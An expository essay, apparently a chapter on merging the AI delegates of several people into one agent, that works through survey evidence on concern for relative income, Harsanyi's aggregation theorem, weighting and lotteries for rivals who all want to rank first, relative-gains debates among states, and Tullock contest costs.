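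In Costa Rica, 44% of the students had an alpha below 0.125 and 31% had one above 0.83, the highest value the questions could detect. In Sweden, 48% had an alpha above 0.74. They would rather have their relative earn 14,800 crowns a month where the average was 13,450 than 27,000 where the average was 30,000, so they gave up almost half the income to move the relative from below average to above it.

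The averages depend heavily on these people. Nobody knows how far their alphas lie above the highest value the questions tested, so the researchers had to assign them values, 0.95 in Costa Rica and an average of 0.87 in Sweden. With these values, the group accounts for more than 70% of the average alpha for income in each survey. Without the group, the average would be about 0.17 in Costa Rica and 0.28 in Sweden.

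Some of their answers also don't look like a wish to rank above others. In the last Costa Rican question, the grandchild earns 300,000 colones in a society where the average is 360,000, or 200,000 in one where the average is 240,000. He earns 83% of the average in both. The students who chose the poorer society gave up a third of his income without putting him above anyone new, and only narrowed his gap with the average from 60,000 colones to 40,000.

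Alpizar and colleagues offer two explanations. Some students may have followed a simple rule to save effort, such as always choosing the society with the lower average. Others may have answered to match their image of themselves as someone who does or doesn't care about status. Leaving out everyone who gave the same kind of answer for all the goods widens the gap between goods. In a version of the formula that uses the ratio of incomes instead of the difference, leaving them out raises the figure for cars from 0.55 to 0.60 and lowers the figure for insurance from 0.41 to 0.38.

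There is also a theoretical reason to doubt that many people have an alpha of 1 for income. Alpizar and colleagues show that a person's alpha for income is a weighted average of her alphas for the things she buys, with weights equal to the share of an extra dollar she would spend on each. If she would spend half of it on housing and half on vacations, and her alphas matched the Costa Rican averages, her alpha for income would be about 0.44. It would be 1 only if she cared solely about how she compares with others on everything she spends extra money on, including dental care and heating. A very rich person might come closer than most if she spent nearly all of her extra money on outdoing others.

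*Is relative income of overriding importance for individuals?* rejects the survey evidence. It argues that the answers depend on how researchers construct the survey and how much respondents know, and that people's real choices show that they care about real income. The objection to the surveys has some merit. For example, the instructions say that prices are the same in both societies, but a respondent who doubts this will expect the poorer society to be cheaper and may choose it for that reason, even if they don't care about rank.

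The laboratory experiments use small amounts of real money. Someone who would pay a little to destroy a stranger's winnings might not give up a bedroom to keep her neighbour's house smaller. The Californian and Norwegian studies concern people's actual salaries, but they measure satisfaction rather than what anyone would sacrifice to rank higher.

The argument from real choices is weaker than it seems. As Luttmer explains, an individual usually has to take other people's incomes as given, so a concern for relative income may not affect her behaviour. If m is fixed, Ana maximises y − αm by earning as much as she can, whether her alpha is 0 or 0.9. Her choice of where to live might reveal something, since she could move to a poorer area to feel richer, but people are bad at predicting how new neighbours will change their standards. She has few other chances to act on her alpha. An agent that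 controlled both Ana's income and Ben's could change m, so her alpha would affect what it should do for her.

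## Can one utility function serve people who all want to rank first?

An agent that controlled both Ana's and Ben's incomes would need a rule for weighing her goals against his. Writers on merging usually assume a weighted sum of the two utility functions, and the main argument for it is a theorem that the economist John Harsanyi proved in 1955. The theorem doesn't require people's goals to be compatible, so it applies even to two neighbours who only want to rank above each other. A joint utility function therefore exists for them, but it is less clear how it could benefit them.

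### Harsanyi's theorem

Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, considered a group choosing between lotteries over outcomes. He assumed that every member maximises expected utility, and that the group does too, as if it were one more person. He also assumed that they all agree on the probabilities. Finally, the group respects unanimity, so if all its members are indifferent between two lotteries, the group is indifferent as well. It follows that the group's utility function is a weighted sum of its members' utility functions, which Mongin (1994) writes as

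u = a₁u₁ + a₂u₂ + … + aₙuₙ + b

The constant b makes no difference to any choice. *Harsanyi Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* uses a stronger unanimity condition, under which if one lottery is at least as good as another for everyone, it is also at least as good for the group. This rules out negative weights, which would make the group work against one of its members.

A small example shows why the formula has to be a plain sum. Suppose the group gives a score of 0.6 to an outcome where Ana has utility 1 and Ben has 0, and 0.4 to the reverse. Because the group maximises expected utility, it must score a coin toss between the two outcomes at 0.5. The toss gives Ana and Ben an expected utility of 0.5 each. If another option gives each of them 0.5 for certain, both are indifferent between that option and the toss, so the group must score it at 0.5 too, with no bonus for treating them equally.

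Principals designing a successor have a practical reason to want it to meet these conditions. *Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV*, a forum post, applies the theorem to an AI that acts for all of humanity. CEV, or coherent extrapolated volition, is the idea that such an AI should do what people would want if they knew and understood more. The post argues that any rule other than a weighted sum can lead the AI to a choice that is bad for everyone it serves.

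In an example from the discussion below the post, two people face three possible outcomes, worth 0, 1 and 4 to one of them and 4, 1 and 0 to the other. Their agent must choose either between the first two outcomes or between the last two, with a 50% chance of each. An agent that maximises the lower of the two payoffs picks the middle outcome both times, so each person gets 1. An agent that maximises the sum picks the first outcome in one case and the last in the other, so each person expects 2. Both people would prefer the second agent if they had to choose before knowing which decision was coming.

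In *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, Critch (2017) also arrives at weighted sums, but by a different argument. He proves that a policy, meaning a complete plan for what an agent will do in every situation, is Pareto-efficient if and only if it maximises some weighted sum of the principals' expected utilities, with no weight below zero. His proof assumes that the agent can choose between policies at random. So if the delegates reach an efficient compromise by haggling, some set of weights describes it, even if they never mention weights.

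The theorem leaves the weights open. *Harsanyi's simple proof of utilitarianism* says that everyone gets a vote but some people's votes may count more. The theorem's moral meaning is also in dispute. Mongin argued that he had answered at least one objection from the economist Amartya Sen, but thought that several questions of interpretation remained unsettled. Delegates can set these questions aside, because the weights in a merger only have to determine how the successor will choose, not measure how much anyone's welfare matters.

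The assumption of shared probabilities is a more serious restriction. Mongin and Pivato (2016), in *Social Evaluation under Risk and Uncertainty*, explain that Harsanyi's results don't carry over to people who form their own probabilities. Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler adapt the unanimity condition to recover a version of the theorem in which the group averages its members' beliefs as well as their utilities. Ana and Ben agree about the facts, so the original theorem is enough for them.

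### Two neighbours and one top place

Suppose Ana and Ben care only about which of them is on top. Count the top place as 1 and the bottom place as 0 for each of them. If Ana's chance of the top place is u, her expected utility is also u, and Ben's is 1 − u. If Ana's weight is w and Ben's is 1 − w, the joint utility is

wu + (1 − w)(1 − u) = (2w − 1)u + (1 − w)

Only the first term on the right depends on who wins. When w is ½, that term is zero and the joint utility is always ½, so the merged agent is indifferent between Ana on top, Ben on top and any lottery between them. When w is above ½, the joint utility rises with u, so the agent puts Ana on top for certain. When w is below ½, it puts Ben on top for certain. With a weight of 0.51, Ana on top scores 0.51 and Ben on top scores 0.49, so the agent always chooses Ana.

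The cake in Critch and Russell's example was much easier to share than first place. The agent split it in half at any weight between one third and two thirds, because Alice valued half a cake at more than half the value of a whole one. But under expected utility, a 50% chance of first place is worth exactly half as much as first place.

The difference shows on a graph with Ana's expected utility on one axis and Ben's on the other, where each policy is a point. Choosing weights sets the slope of a ruler, which then slides in from the outside until it touches the set of achievable points. If the edge of the set bulges outward, a ruler at each slope touches it at a different point, and the weights select a compromise. For the neighbours, the edge is a straight line from (1, 0) to (0, 1). The ruler touches the whole line if it has the same slope, and otherwise touches only one end.

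Critch calls such a flat stretch a facet and points out that choosing weights can't make an agent pick a particular point on it. He suggests changing the principals' utility functions very slightly so that the edge curves. For Ana and Ben, this could mean telling the agent to value an even chance slightly more than they do.

Even equal weights depend on a convention for scaling each person's utility. Doubling all of Ana's numbers wouldn't change her choices, but an agent that then added her utility to Ben's would always rank her first. The discussion of *Harsanyi’s Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV* notes that someone might insist on a scale that blatantly favours them, and that no scale is objectively unbiased. Running each person's scale from 0 for the bottom place to 1 for the top seems fair, but the theorem doesn't single it out. Every delegate also has a reason to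 overstate its principal's case, and here a tiny overstatement is enough to put that principal first every time.

The unanimity condition doesn't help to choose w either. It can rule out a joint function only if both people prefer one option to another, and whatever raises Ana's chance of the top place lowers Ben's. The forum post separately assumes that everyone ranks at least two options the same way, and describes this as almost always true. Its example is that even terrorists who hate your freedom care about something other than the opposite of what you care about. Ana and Ben violate this assumption only because their example leaves out everything else they want.

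### Three neighbours

Adding a third neighbour, Carla, creates a middle place. Suppose all three value first place at 1, second place at 0.4 and last place at 0. If the merged agent adds their utilities, the total is 1.4 in each of the six possible orders, so it is indifferent again. A fair lottery over the orders gives each neighbour a one-in-three chance of each place, for an expected utility of about 0.47.

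With unequal weights, the highest-scoring order ranks people by weight. If Ana has a weight of 0.5, Ben 0.3 and Carla 0.2, the order Ana, Ben, Carla scores 0.5 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.62. Swapping Ben and Carla lowers the score to 0.58, and swapping Ana and Ben lowers it to 0.50. Any swap that puts a person with a lower weight above a person with a higher one lowers the score by the difference between their weights times the difference in value between their places. Even with nearly equal weights of 0.34, 0.333 and 0.327, Ana still comes first every time and Carla last.

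The agent can do more if the neighbours value the places differently. Suppose Ana dreads being last and values the middle place at 0.9, while Ben and Carla care mostly about winning and value it at 0.1. The fair lottery gives Ana about 0.63 and the other two about 0.37 each. If the agent always puts Ana in the middle and tosses a coin to decide whether Ben or Carla comes first, Ana gets 0.9 and the others expect 0.5 each. All three do better, even though they care only about rank. The people in Kuziemko's experiments who took gambles to escape last place may have had preferences somewhat like Ana's. This can't happen with only two people, because there is no middle place.

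### Drawing the weights by lottery

An indifferent agent gives Ben little assurance of a fair chance. At equal weights it has no reason to prefer a fair toss to putting Ana first, so any other consideration could decide the outcome. If Ana's house is already a little bigger, putting her first may be slightly cheaper, and the agent would then do it every time.

Dai described this problem in 2008 with two imaginary AIs, one of which wants to turn the universe into paperclips and the other into staples. Each gets utility 1 if at least 60% of the accessible universe becomes its item, and 0 otherwise. At most one can succeed, and both could fail, for example by fighting a ruinous war or by converting half each. A successor that maximised the sum of their utilities would pursue whichever goal was likelier to succeed, even if the difference was tiny. The AI with the less promising goal would foresee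 this and refuse to merge. It would agree only if the successor gave it close to an even chance, but an expected-utility maximiser can't prefer a coin toss between two outcomes to both of those outcomes.

Fairness often involves preferring a lottery to each of its possible outcomes. A commenter on *Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV* imagines six people who want a slice of pie that nobody can cut. Rolling a die seems fair, but an agent that prefers the roll to each of its six results is not maximising expected utility. If one of the six likes pie a little more than the others, an agent that maximises expected utility will give her the slice without rolling.

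The proposed solution is to hold the lottery before the successor exists. In the same discussion, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky suggested a version of this in which the AI's utility function depends on a coin toss. The delegates first agree on how likely each principal should be to win. They then put their resources under joint control, draw the weights with a device that both sides trust, and build an ordinary expected-utility maximiser with those weights. For Ana and Ben, heads could mean a weight of 0.6 for Ana and tails a weight of 0.6 for Ben, giving each an even chance. If Ana's bargaining position is stronger, they can use a device that gives her a 70% chance of winning. Fixed weights can't give her a 70% chance, because any advantage in weight guarantees her the top place.

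Dai accepted that this works technically but didn't find it satisfying. He objected that the principals choose the lottery themselves, and that the successor they end up with wants either Ana or Ben on top, so it doesn't embody what they jointly want. This matters for a theory of what makes a group rational. It probably matters less to Ana and Ben, who care about their chances of winning and not about what the successor's utility function expresses. But their agreement would then consist of the draw as well as a joint utility function, and the draw would be what made it acceptable to both.

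Both delegates have to give up control of their resources before the draw, because once the coin has landed the loser has no reason to go through with the merger. They also need a draw whose result nobody can predict, even with full knowledge of how the successor will work. Otherwise, as the discussion points out, people could study the design and try to stop the project if they learned they would lose.

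Ana and Ben could play chess for the top place instead of tossing a coin. If each were 60% sure of winning, both would prefer this, because each would expect 0.6 instead of 0.5. This is the same kind of bet as the one on the colour of the cake, and it works only because at least one of them is wrong about the odds.

### Being level and being above

People who all want to rank first can therefore have a joint utility function. Ana and Ben have one for every value of w, and an agent that maximises any of them will act efficiently, because every way of filling the top place is efficient. But no joint function can give both of them what they want, whatever its weights or formula, because only one person can be first.

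Some people who care about rank, however, only want nobody to be above them. Equal houses are enough for them, but not for people who want to be ahead.

Many people are probably somewhere in between, and a single number can describe where. Let t be the value of a tie when the top place is worth 1 and the bottom place 0. To find Ana's t, a delegate could offer her a choice between a guaranteed tie and a gamble that puts her in either the top or the bottom place, and ask what chance of the top place she would need to take the gamble. If she would need at least 80%, her t is 0.8.

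Suppose Ben's t is the same. A tie then has a joint utility of wt + (1 − w)t = t, while putting Ana on top scores w and putting Ben on top scores 1 − w. The agent chooses the tie if t is larger than both. If t is 0.8, it keeps the neighbours level at any w between 0.2 and 0.8, so small changes in the weights no longer matter and neither delegate gains much by bargaining over them. If t is ½, both neighbours value a tie the same as a coin toss for the top spot, and if t is lower, they prefer the coin toss. Maria Callas's contract, taken at face value, had a t of zero, since a tie would have breached it.

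Nobody seems to have measured t directly. Card and colleagues' California study suggests t may be high for many people, and Solnick's later work suggests it is below 1.

In larger groups too, equality satisfies everyone if each person wants nobody above them. But no ranking can put everyone above someone else, because whoever is at the bottom, alone or tied, has nobody below them. If everyone has an alpha of 1, their utilities always add up to zero, because the gaps between each person's income and the average of the others' incomes cancel out.

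An agent can equalise houses or incomes, although people may have to give up something they would otherwise enjoy. Talent and charm are hard to equalise, and people in groups without official ranks still notice whose opinion counts.

### Is the task impossible?

Phil Goetz made a pessimistic argument around 2010 in an essay about friendly AI, meaning an AI that reliably acts on human values. He had been reading the memoirs of the actor George Hamilton and the film producer Robert Evans, and noticed that some of the very rich people in them wanted the longest yacht but had no opinion on how long a yacht should be.

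Goetz distinguished values that people can all satisfy together from values, like status, that they can't. He wrote that serving the first kind is a tough task for an AI, but serving the second is impossible, because it is very hard to raise one person's status without lowering someone else's. He mentioned some far-fetched ways out, such as sending people on trips at close to the speed of light so that their time at the top seemed longer to them than their time at the bottom. He added that for someone who wanted to maximise average utility, the best solution was probably to kill everyone painlessly except one man and one woman. He concluded that reconciling all human values is not much easier than reconciling all possible values.

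Goetz is right that no AI can put everyone on top, but his remark about killing people depends on leaving the dead out of the average. A merged agent serves a fixed set of principals. If it killed Ben to make Ana first, Ben's utility would still be in the sum, and his delegate would never have agreed to a merger that allowed this. For a fixed set of people who value the ranks in the same way, average utility is the same in every ranking. The agent must then choose a ranking that all the delegates can accept, which is difficult but possible.

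Other participants in the discussion replied that status doesn't dominate what people want. One of them argued that a middle-class person today has a far better life than a king of 4000 BC. He thought evolution couldn't produce people who cared about status above everything else, because it doesn't allow large and complex differences between members of the same species. Nobody ran a survey, but Goetz guessed that 75% of modern people would say they'd rather have been the king, and gave even odds that the true figure lay between 25% and 95%.

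Someone else gave Kim Jong Il as an example of a person who kept his country poor to keep his own power. But others pointed out that he wasn't giving up much comfort, since he was known for importing cognac and owned about 20,000 films.

The evolutionary argument isn't very strong. A drive that everyone has can be much stronger in some people than in others without any complex new mechanism, as appetite is. The surveys about imaginary societies give some support to both sides, because a sizeable minority answered as if they cared about little except relative income, though some of them may have meant something else. So the reply probably holds for most people, since a merged agent could offer them comforts as well as rank. It may not hold for everyone, and a merger that included everyone would have to include the exceptions.

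### Could one person's rank count for more?

Dai returned to the subject in a short post in February 2026, suggesting that status contests aren't literally constant-sum because people may not all count equally. On some theories in physics and philosophy, observers differ in *measure*, which is roughly how much of reality their experience makes up. For example, if an advanced civilisation ran many simulations of some people and few of others, the first group would have more measure.

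Dai also posted a longer explanation, which he had asked an AI model to write, with a numerical example. One person has a measure of 2 and the other a measure of 1, and the winner of a contest gains 10 while the loser loses 10. The weighted total is 2 × 10 − 10 = 10 if the first person wins and −10 if the second wins. Someone who suspects that he has more measure than his rivals might therefore let his wish for status prevail more often. Dai thought there was also a more ordinary reason to do so, because a person's wish for status is one of his values and ought to prevail sometimes, when that does little harm to others.

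This calculation uses the neighbours' formula with w at two thirds. Unequal weights make the weighted total depend on who wins, but there is still no outcome that both people prefer to another. According to *"Zero Sum" is a misnomer*, the payoffs in a zero-sum game have to be utilities, not resources such as money or power. Each person's utility scale is arbitrary, so doubling one side's numbers changes the sum but not what anyone would do. Drissen argues that positional competitions, as most philosophers now understand them, are hardly ever zero-sum, and proposes calling them *win-lose* instead. That name suits Ana and Ben, since one of them succeeds only if the other fails, whatever scale or weights anyone uses.

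Readers of Dai's post raised other objections. One imagined that, of Alice and Bob, one has 95% of the measure and the other 5%. Alice reasons that she is probably the one with 95%, because she is the one having the experience, and concludes that she should steal Bob's pie. But Bob can reason the same way and steal hers. Another reader found it odd that two people in the same conversation should differ in measure, since anyone who simulates the conversation has to simulate both of them. A celebrity might appear in a thousand simulations, but so would the people he talks to. A third doubted that there is any "cosmic utility" beyond the utilities of individuals. He thought it more likely that rivals have different ideas of what gives them status, so one can gain more than the other loses.

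The idea would be little use to delegates even if it were correct. Ben's delegate has no reason to accept a lower weight because Ana makes up more of reality. A voluntary merger has to offer him at least what he could get by staying out, and that depends on what he and Ana control, not on their measure.

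## Does caring about rank spoil cooperation on everything else?

If Ana and Ben care only about the top place, a merged agent can offer them little beyond a fair draw for it. But most people also want things for themselves, and an agent acting for both neighbours can provide more of those than two agents acting separately. How much of that benefit remains depends on alpha, the share of the value of an extra dollar that comes from getting ahead of others.

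### Two people who want both

Alpha applies to gains in the same way as to incomes. If a project gives Ana a gain of *a* and Ben a gain of *b*, their utilities change by

Ana: a − αb

Ben: b − αa

These add up to (1 − α)(a + b). Each dollar counts in full for the person who gets it, but a share α is subtracted because the other person dislikes falling behind. If α is below 1, the sum is positive whenever the total gain is, and an equal split leaves both neighbours better off. If α is 1, the sum is always zero, so no project can help one neighbour without hurting the other.

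Suppose alpha is 0.8, which is well above the survey averages but makes the effect easy to see. The agent finds a project that would give Ana 10 and Ben 7. Ana's utility would rise by 10 − 5.6 = 4.4. Ben's would change by 7 − 8 = −1, so he refuses the project even though he would gain 7. But if Ana gives him 1.5 of her gain, each gets 8.5, and both utilities rise by 8.5 − 6.8 = 1.7.

The split can be unequal. Each neighbour accepts any share above α/(1 + α) of the total, which is 44% here, or about 7.56 out of 17. With an α of 0.4, the average for income among the Costa Rican students, a 29% share would be enough. So the more the neighbours care about standing, the fewer splits they can both accept, but as long as α is below 1, they both prefer at least one split to no project.

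Some gains can't be transferred. If a bypass shortens Ana's drive more than Ben's, she can't give him some of her saved minutes, so he accepts the project only if his gain is at least α times hers. With α = 0.8, he needs 8 when she gets 10, and he would reject a bypass that gives him 7. A merged agent can get around this more easily than two delegates who negotiate one project at a time. It can combine that bypass with a project that gives 10 to Ben and 7 to Ana, so that each gains 17 and each utility rises by 3.4.

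### Choosing the weights

Weights that would be harmless for people who ignored each other can be harmful here. If Ana's weight is *w* and Ben's is 1 − *w*, the joint utility of a project is

[w − α(1 − w)]a + [(1 − w) − αw]b

With an alpha of 0.8, both brackets are positive only if *w* is between 0.44 and 0.56. With a weight of 0.6 for Ana, the formula becomes 0.28a − 0.08b, so the agent counts any gain for Ben as a loss. If somebody gave Ben firewood that he couldn't pass on, this agent would rather burn it than let him use it. Burning it is Pareto-efficient, since Ana prefers Ben not to have it.

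Equal weights avoid this but don't determine who gets what, because the agent scores a split of 10 and 7 the same as 8.5 each. If Ana's weight rises to 0.52 and the gains can be transferred, the agent gives her all 17, and Ben ends up 13.6 worse off than with no project. So his delegate should make sure the agreement guarantees him a minimum share. The guarantee matters less if each extra comfort is worth less than the one before, as with Alice's cake, because the agent then has a reason to divide the gains.

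### People who care only about the ratio

Some people may compare incomes by ratio instead of by difference. Suppose Ana has 100, Ben has 50, and each cares only about their own income divided by the other's. Ana's utility is 2 and Ben's is ½. If the merged agent multiplies both incomes by the same factor, these utilities stay the same. Any change that raises Ana's ratio lowers Ben's, so no way of dividing growth can make both better off.

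An equal gain isn't neutral for them either. If each gets 10 more, Ana's ratio falls from 2 to 1.83, so she objects. To keep her ratio at 2, she would need 20 for every 10 that Ben got. Two people with an alpha of 1 who compared differences would both be indifferent to an equal gain. The Open University's *China and the USA* likewise argues that states that focus only on relative capabilities will jointly agree only to changes that keep their relative position.

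The two could still agree on a gamble. If they start equally rich, a coin toss that leaves one of them twice as rich as the other raises the expected ratio of each person's wealth to the other's from 1 to 1.25. But the agent could produce this result by making one of them poorer, so it isn't a reason to want growth. The gamble also doesn't appeal to anyone who dislikes being half as rich as much as they enjoy being twice as rich.

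When Ana's concern for rank is less extreme, she still gains if both incomes grow at the same rate. For example, if her utility is her income divided by the 0.8 power of Ben's income, doubling both incomes raises it by about 15%.

### Small groups and the whole street

With more than two people, each person's utility changes by their own gain minus α times the others' average gain. These changes again sum to (1 − α) times the total gain. If people's alphas differ, each person's gain is weighted in the sum by 1 minus the average alpha of everyone else. But one person can still object to a plan that is good on average. Someone with an alpha of 1 loses from any plan that gives her less than the others' average gain, and she is indifferent to a plan that gives everyone equal gains.

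Now suppose that only two of *n* people cooperate and gain 1 each. Each of the pair gets 1 − α/(n − 1), because the partner is only one of the n − 1 others in the average. Each outsider loses 2α/(n − 1). The results below are for groups of different sizes in a street of six neighbours, where α is 0.8 and every member of the group gains 1.

| Members of the group | Each member | Each outsider |
|---|---|---|
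| 2 | 0.84 | −0.32 |
| 3 | 0.68 | −0.48 |
| 4 | 0.52 | −0.64 |
| 5 | 0.36 | −0.80 |
| 6 | 0.20 | – |

Any outsider gains 1 by joining, but each newcomer leaves every existing member 0.16 worse off. If two people keep their project to themselves, each gets more than four times as much as each person gets when the whole street cooperates.

The members may still want a newcomer if she brings them something. A group of two will welcome a third neighbour only if she raises each member's own gain by at least 0.19. A sixth neighbour has to raise the own gain of each of the other five by 0.44, because most of what they gain together cancels out when they compare themselves with each other.

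She can also get in by sharing what she gains. If she gains 1 by joining, the others will accept her as long as she keeps no more than about 0.31 and divides the rest among them. All six are then at least as well off as before, but she remains well below the other five. So a merger that starts with a small group can grow to include everyone, if the latecomers accept a lower rank.

Small groups can also form within a street where everyone could cooperate. If a pair has its own project, each member gains 0.84 by going ahead with it, whatever the others do. If all three pairs do this, everyone ends up at 0.20. With an alpha of 1, each pair would still have a reason to go ahead, but everyone would end up at zero.

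In a town of 10,001 people, two traders who gain 1 each lose only 0.00008 each from comparing themselves with each other. This may be why people who care a lot about rank trade so readily with strangers. But if everyone in the town gains 1, comparison removes four fifths of the benefit, as in the street, and leaves each person with 0.2. Suppose each person minds giving up the off switch on her delegate as much as losing 0.3 of utility. A pair would still merge, because each would be about 0.7 better off, but the town would not.

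People usually compare themselves with a narrower group than their whole town. The Americans in Luttmer's study reacted mainly to neighbours with a similar education, and the Californian employees to colleagues in their own department. The relevant *n* may therefore be quite small even in a large merger, and the people someone compares herself with are often those she would most naturally cooperate with.

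### The argument about states

Political scientists have debated similar calculations for states instead of neighbours. In the 1980s, *neoliberal institutionalists* held that states can cooperate, and that international institutions can help them, although no government stands above them to enforce agreements. Grieco (1988), in *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation*, replied that they had misread *realism*, the theory that the lack of such a government makes states distrust each other and worry about their relative power. Lieshout (1992), in *Neo-institutional realism*, quotes Grieco's main claim that a state will turn down, leave or limit an arrangement if it thinks its partners gain more from it, even if its own gains are large.

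Grieco expressed this as a formula. A state's utility is its own gain minus *k* times the amount by which its partner's gain exceeds its own, where *k* measures how sensitive the state is to gaps. Grieco thought *k* was always above zero, even between allies. This rearranges to the neighbours' formula multiplied by 1 + *k*, with α = *k*/(1 + *k*). Ben's α of 0.8 corresponds to a *k* of 4, and no finite *k* gives an α of 1.

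So Grieco's formula allows more cooperation than he claims. Lieshout describes a state that would gain 25 while its partner gained 60. With a *k* of 0.7, which is an alpha of about 0.41, its utility is 25 − 0.7 × 35 = 0.5, so it should accept. Lieshout also objects that Grieco ignores what would happen without an agreement. A state that expects a common enemy to destroy it if it stands alone will join an alliance even if its ally gains far more.

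Duncan Snidal answered Grieco in 1991 with a formula in which a state's payoff is its own gain minus *r* times the other's. *Relative Gains and the Dynamics of International Negotiation* (Ebina 2022, in Japanese) summarises his result that a concern for relative gains turned a standard game into a *prisoner's dilemma* only when *r* was high. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by not cooperating, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if neither does.

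For example, suppose Ana and Ben can each contribute materials to a workshop. If both do, each gains 10. If only one does, the other gains 4 and the contributor gains nothing. If neither does, each gains 2. If they don't care about standing, each wants to contribute if the other does, because 10 is more than 4. With an *r* of 0.8, contributing when the other does is worth 10 − 8 = 2, and holding back is worth 4. Each is then better off holding back whatever the other does, although if both hold back they end up with 0.4 each instead of 2. Holding back becomes the better choice once *r* passes 0.6.

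Snidal accepted that concern for relative gains can block cooperation between two states, but found that the effect shrinks as the number of states grows. The workshop illustrates this too. If Ana and Ben live in the street of six and the others do nothing, contributing is worth 8.4 to each when both do it and holding back is worth 4, so the dilemma disappears.

Robert Powell's explanation, also from 1991, assumes that each state cares only about its own gains, but that a state that gains more today might use its lead to attack tomorrow. Suppose Ben has an alpha of zero, and a project again gives Ana 10 and him 7. With her lead, Ana could later take 8 from him by force. If she would lose more than 8 by attacking, she won't attack, and Ben accepts the project. If she would lose only 2, he expects to end up at 7 − 8 = −1, so he refuses. His payoff is −1 as before, but now he refuses because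 he fears an attack, not because he cares about rank. In Powell's account, relative gains therefore matter when a state would lose little by using force.

Grieco, Powell and Snidal debated these models in *The Relative-Gains Problem for International Cooperation* (1993). Grieco thought Snidal's assumptions let him avoid the realist arguments, and that Powell's model, though constructive, left out other reasons why states are sensitive to relative gains. Snidal responded with a further proof that the effect of relative gains shrinks as the number of states grows, this time without the assumptions Grieco disliked.

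In a later paper, *Relative Gains Concerns when the Number of States in the International System Increases*, Mosher (2003) questions how general that result is. Mosher argues that states care about percentage gains and that new states now come from the breakup of existing ones. Under these assumptions, concern about relative gains can keep blocking cooperation in many conditions. Suppose two countries produce 100 each and one of them splits in half. A deal worth 5 each to the intact country and one of the halves is then a 5% gain for the intact country and a 10% gain for the half, so the intact country falls behind in percentage terms.

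Ebina simulated two governments that bargain through negotiators, much as principals would bargain through delegates. The governments begin far from any efficient agreement. In each round, each chooses a negotiator, and the bargain the negotiators strike becomes the starting point for the next round. Each government values a bargain at its own gain minus a fraction of the other's gain. When the fraction was 0.9, the governments got slightly further in ten rounds than governments that ignored each other's gains got in one. They were close to an efficient agreement after 50 rounds and almost exactly there after 100. When the fraction was 1, both governments chose such hardline negotiators that the bargaining made no progress.

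Ebina concludes that even hostile states can cooperate, but warns that each round brings them so little that they may stop talking. The numbers of rounds mean little in themselves, because the model describes one particular bargain in which both governments always care equally about the other's gain. But they do illustrate how people can lose an available gain by giving up too soon, a danger that the formula for a single deal leaves out.

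### Do people think this way about countries?

Surveys on trade suggest that some of them do. Mutz and Kim (2021), in *The Impact of In-group Favoritism on Trade Preferences*, varied which countries gained or lost from a trade policy, and found that Americans chose whatever was best for Americans rather than the policy with the largest total gain. This could mean only that they cared more about people in their own country, which is compatible with an alpha of zero. Yeung and Quek (2022), in *Relative Gains in the Shadow of a Trade War*, provide better evidence. In a survey experiment during the US-China trade war, people wanted to gain more than their foreign trading partner when both sides were gaining.

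It is harder to learn about alpha from what governments do, since even a state that didn't care about rank would want more of a disputed territory. Miller (2024), in *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point*, cites a 1993 agreement in which China and India reaffirmed the status quo on their border. China kept what it had and India got less than it wanted, regardless of any goodwill that followed. Miller argues that dividing a good is always relative. Similarly, Ben might hold out for 8.5 of the 17 because he wants to be level with Ana, or because 8.5 is more than 7.

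### From states to delegates

The arithmetic is the same for principals as for states, but the reasons for caring about relative gains may be different. Grieco's states watch their relative power because their safety depends on it. If two delegates merge, neither principal separately controls the resources for an attack, so a lead no longer makes one a threat to the other. Ben's fear in Powell's example would disappear. So would the defence spending in Fearon's (2018) model in *Cooperation, Conflict, and the Costs of Anarchy*, where arming to deter an attack makes peace less valuable to a state and so adds to the danger. But merging doesn't reduce Ana's alpha if she wants to be ahead for its own sake.

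A merged agent would also escape the prisoner's dilemma in the workshop example, because it would contribute both neighbours' materials itself. The neighbours would still have to agree on how to share the benefits. Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, argues that states have to bargain over terms first and then enforce them. He also argues that when states expect to deal with each other for a long time, a deal is easier to sustain, but each side has more reason to hold out for better terms. A merger may last indefinitely, so delegates could have a strong reason to hold out before they sign. Concern for standing makes agreement harder because it narrows the range of terms that both can accept.

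Snidal's result is less reassuring about delegates than about states. When two of many states make a deal, they lose little in relative terms because most of the others stay out of it. But a merger takes in those others one by one. Suppose the street of six has formed two groups of three, and each group has already made all the gains it can on its own. Merging the groups would give everyone another 1, which adds 0.20 to each person's utility. If one group could instead gain 1 each without the other, its members' utility would rise by 0.68 each. Each group would therefore prefer the separate gain to the merger, even though the merger would produce twice as much in total.

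## What could delegates gain by settling the ranking instead of fighting over it?

Only one neighbour can be on top, so whatever Ana gains by getting there, Ben loses. But both could have used the money and effort they spend competing for something else. Suppose each spends their savings on a grander house, and Ana's turns out grander. Ben has spent his savings and still lost the top place, and Ana has paid for a place she might have had for nothing. Delegates can avoid this waste with a *settlement*, an agreement that fixes who gets which rank without a costly contest.

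### What a contest costs

In the standard model, which the economist Gordon Tullock published in 1980, several rivals spend money or effort to win one prize, and nobody gets their spending back. In the simplest version, a rival's chance of winning is their share of the total spending, so if Ana spends 30 and Ben spends 20, Ana's chance is 60%.

Suppose the top place is worth V to Ana, meaning that she would give up as much as V of her other comforts for it. If she spends x and the other rivals spend S between them, she can expect

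Vx/(x + S) − x

Each extra unit of spending adds less to her chance than the one before. She should stop when another unit adds exactly one unit to the first term, which happens when VS/(x + S)² = 1. If there are n rivals and all are alike, each spends the same amount, so S = (n − 1)x. Solving for x gives

x = (n − 1)V/n²

This is an *equilibrium*, because no rival can do better by spending more or less while the others' spending stays the same. With a prize of 100, the equilibrium is as follows.

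| | Two rivals | Ten rivals |
|---|---|---|
| Each spends | 25 | 9 |
| All spend together | 50 | 90 |
| Each expects from the contest | 25 | 1 |
| Each expects from a fair draw | 50 | 10 |

Two rivals who fight over a prize together use up half its value, and each has the same chance of winning as in a coin toss. With ten rivals, the loss rises to nine tenths of the prize, and each has a one-in-ten chance.

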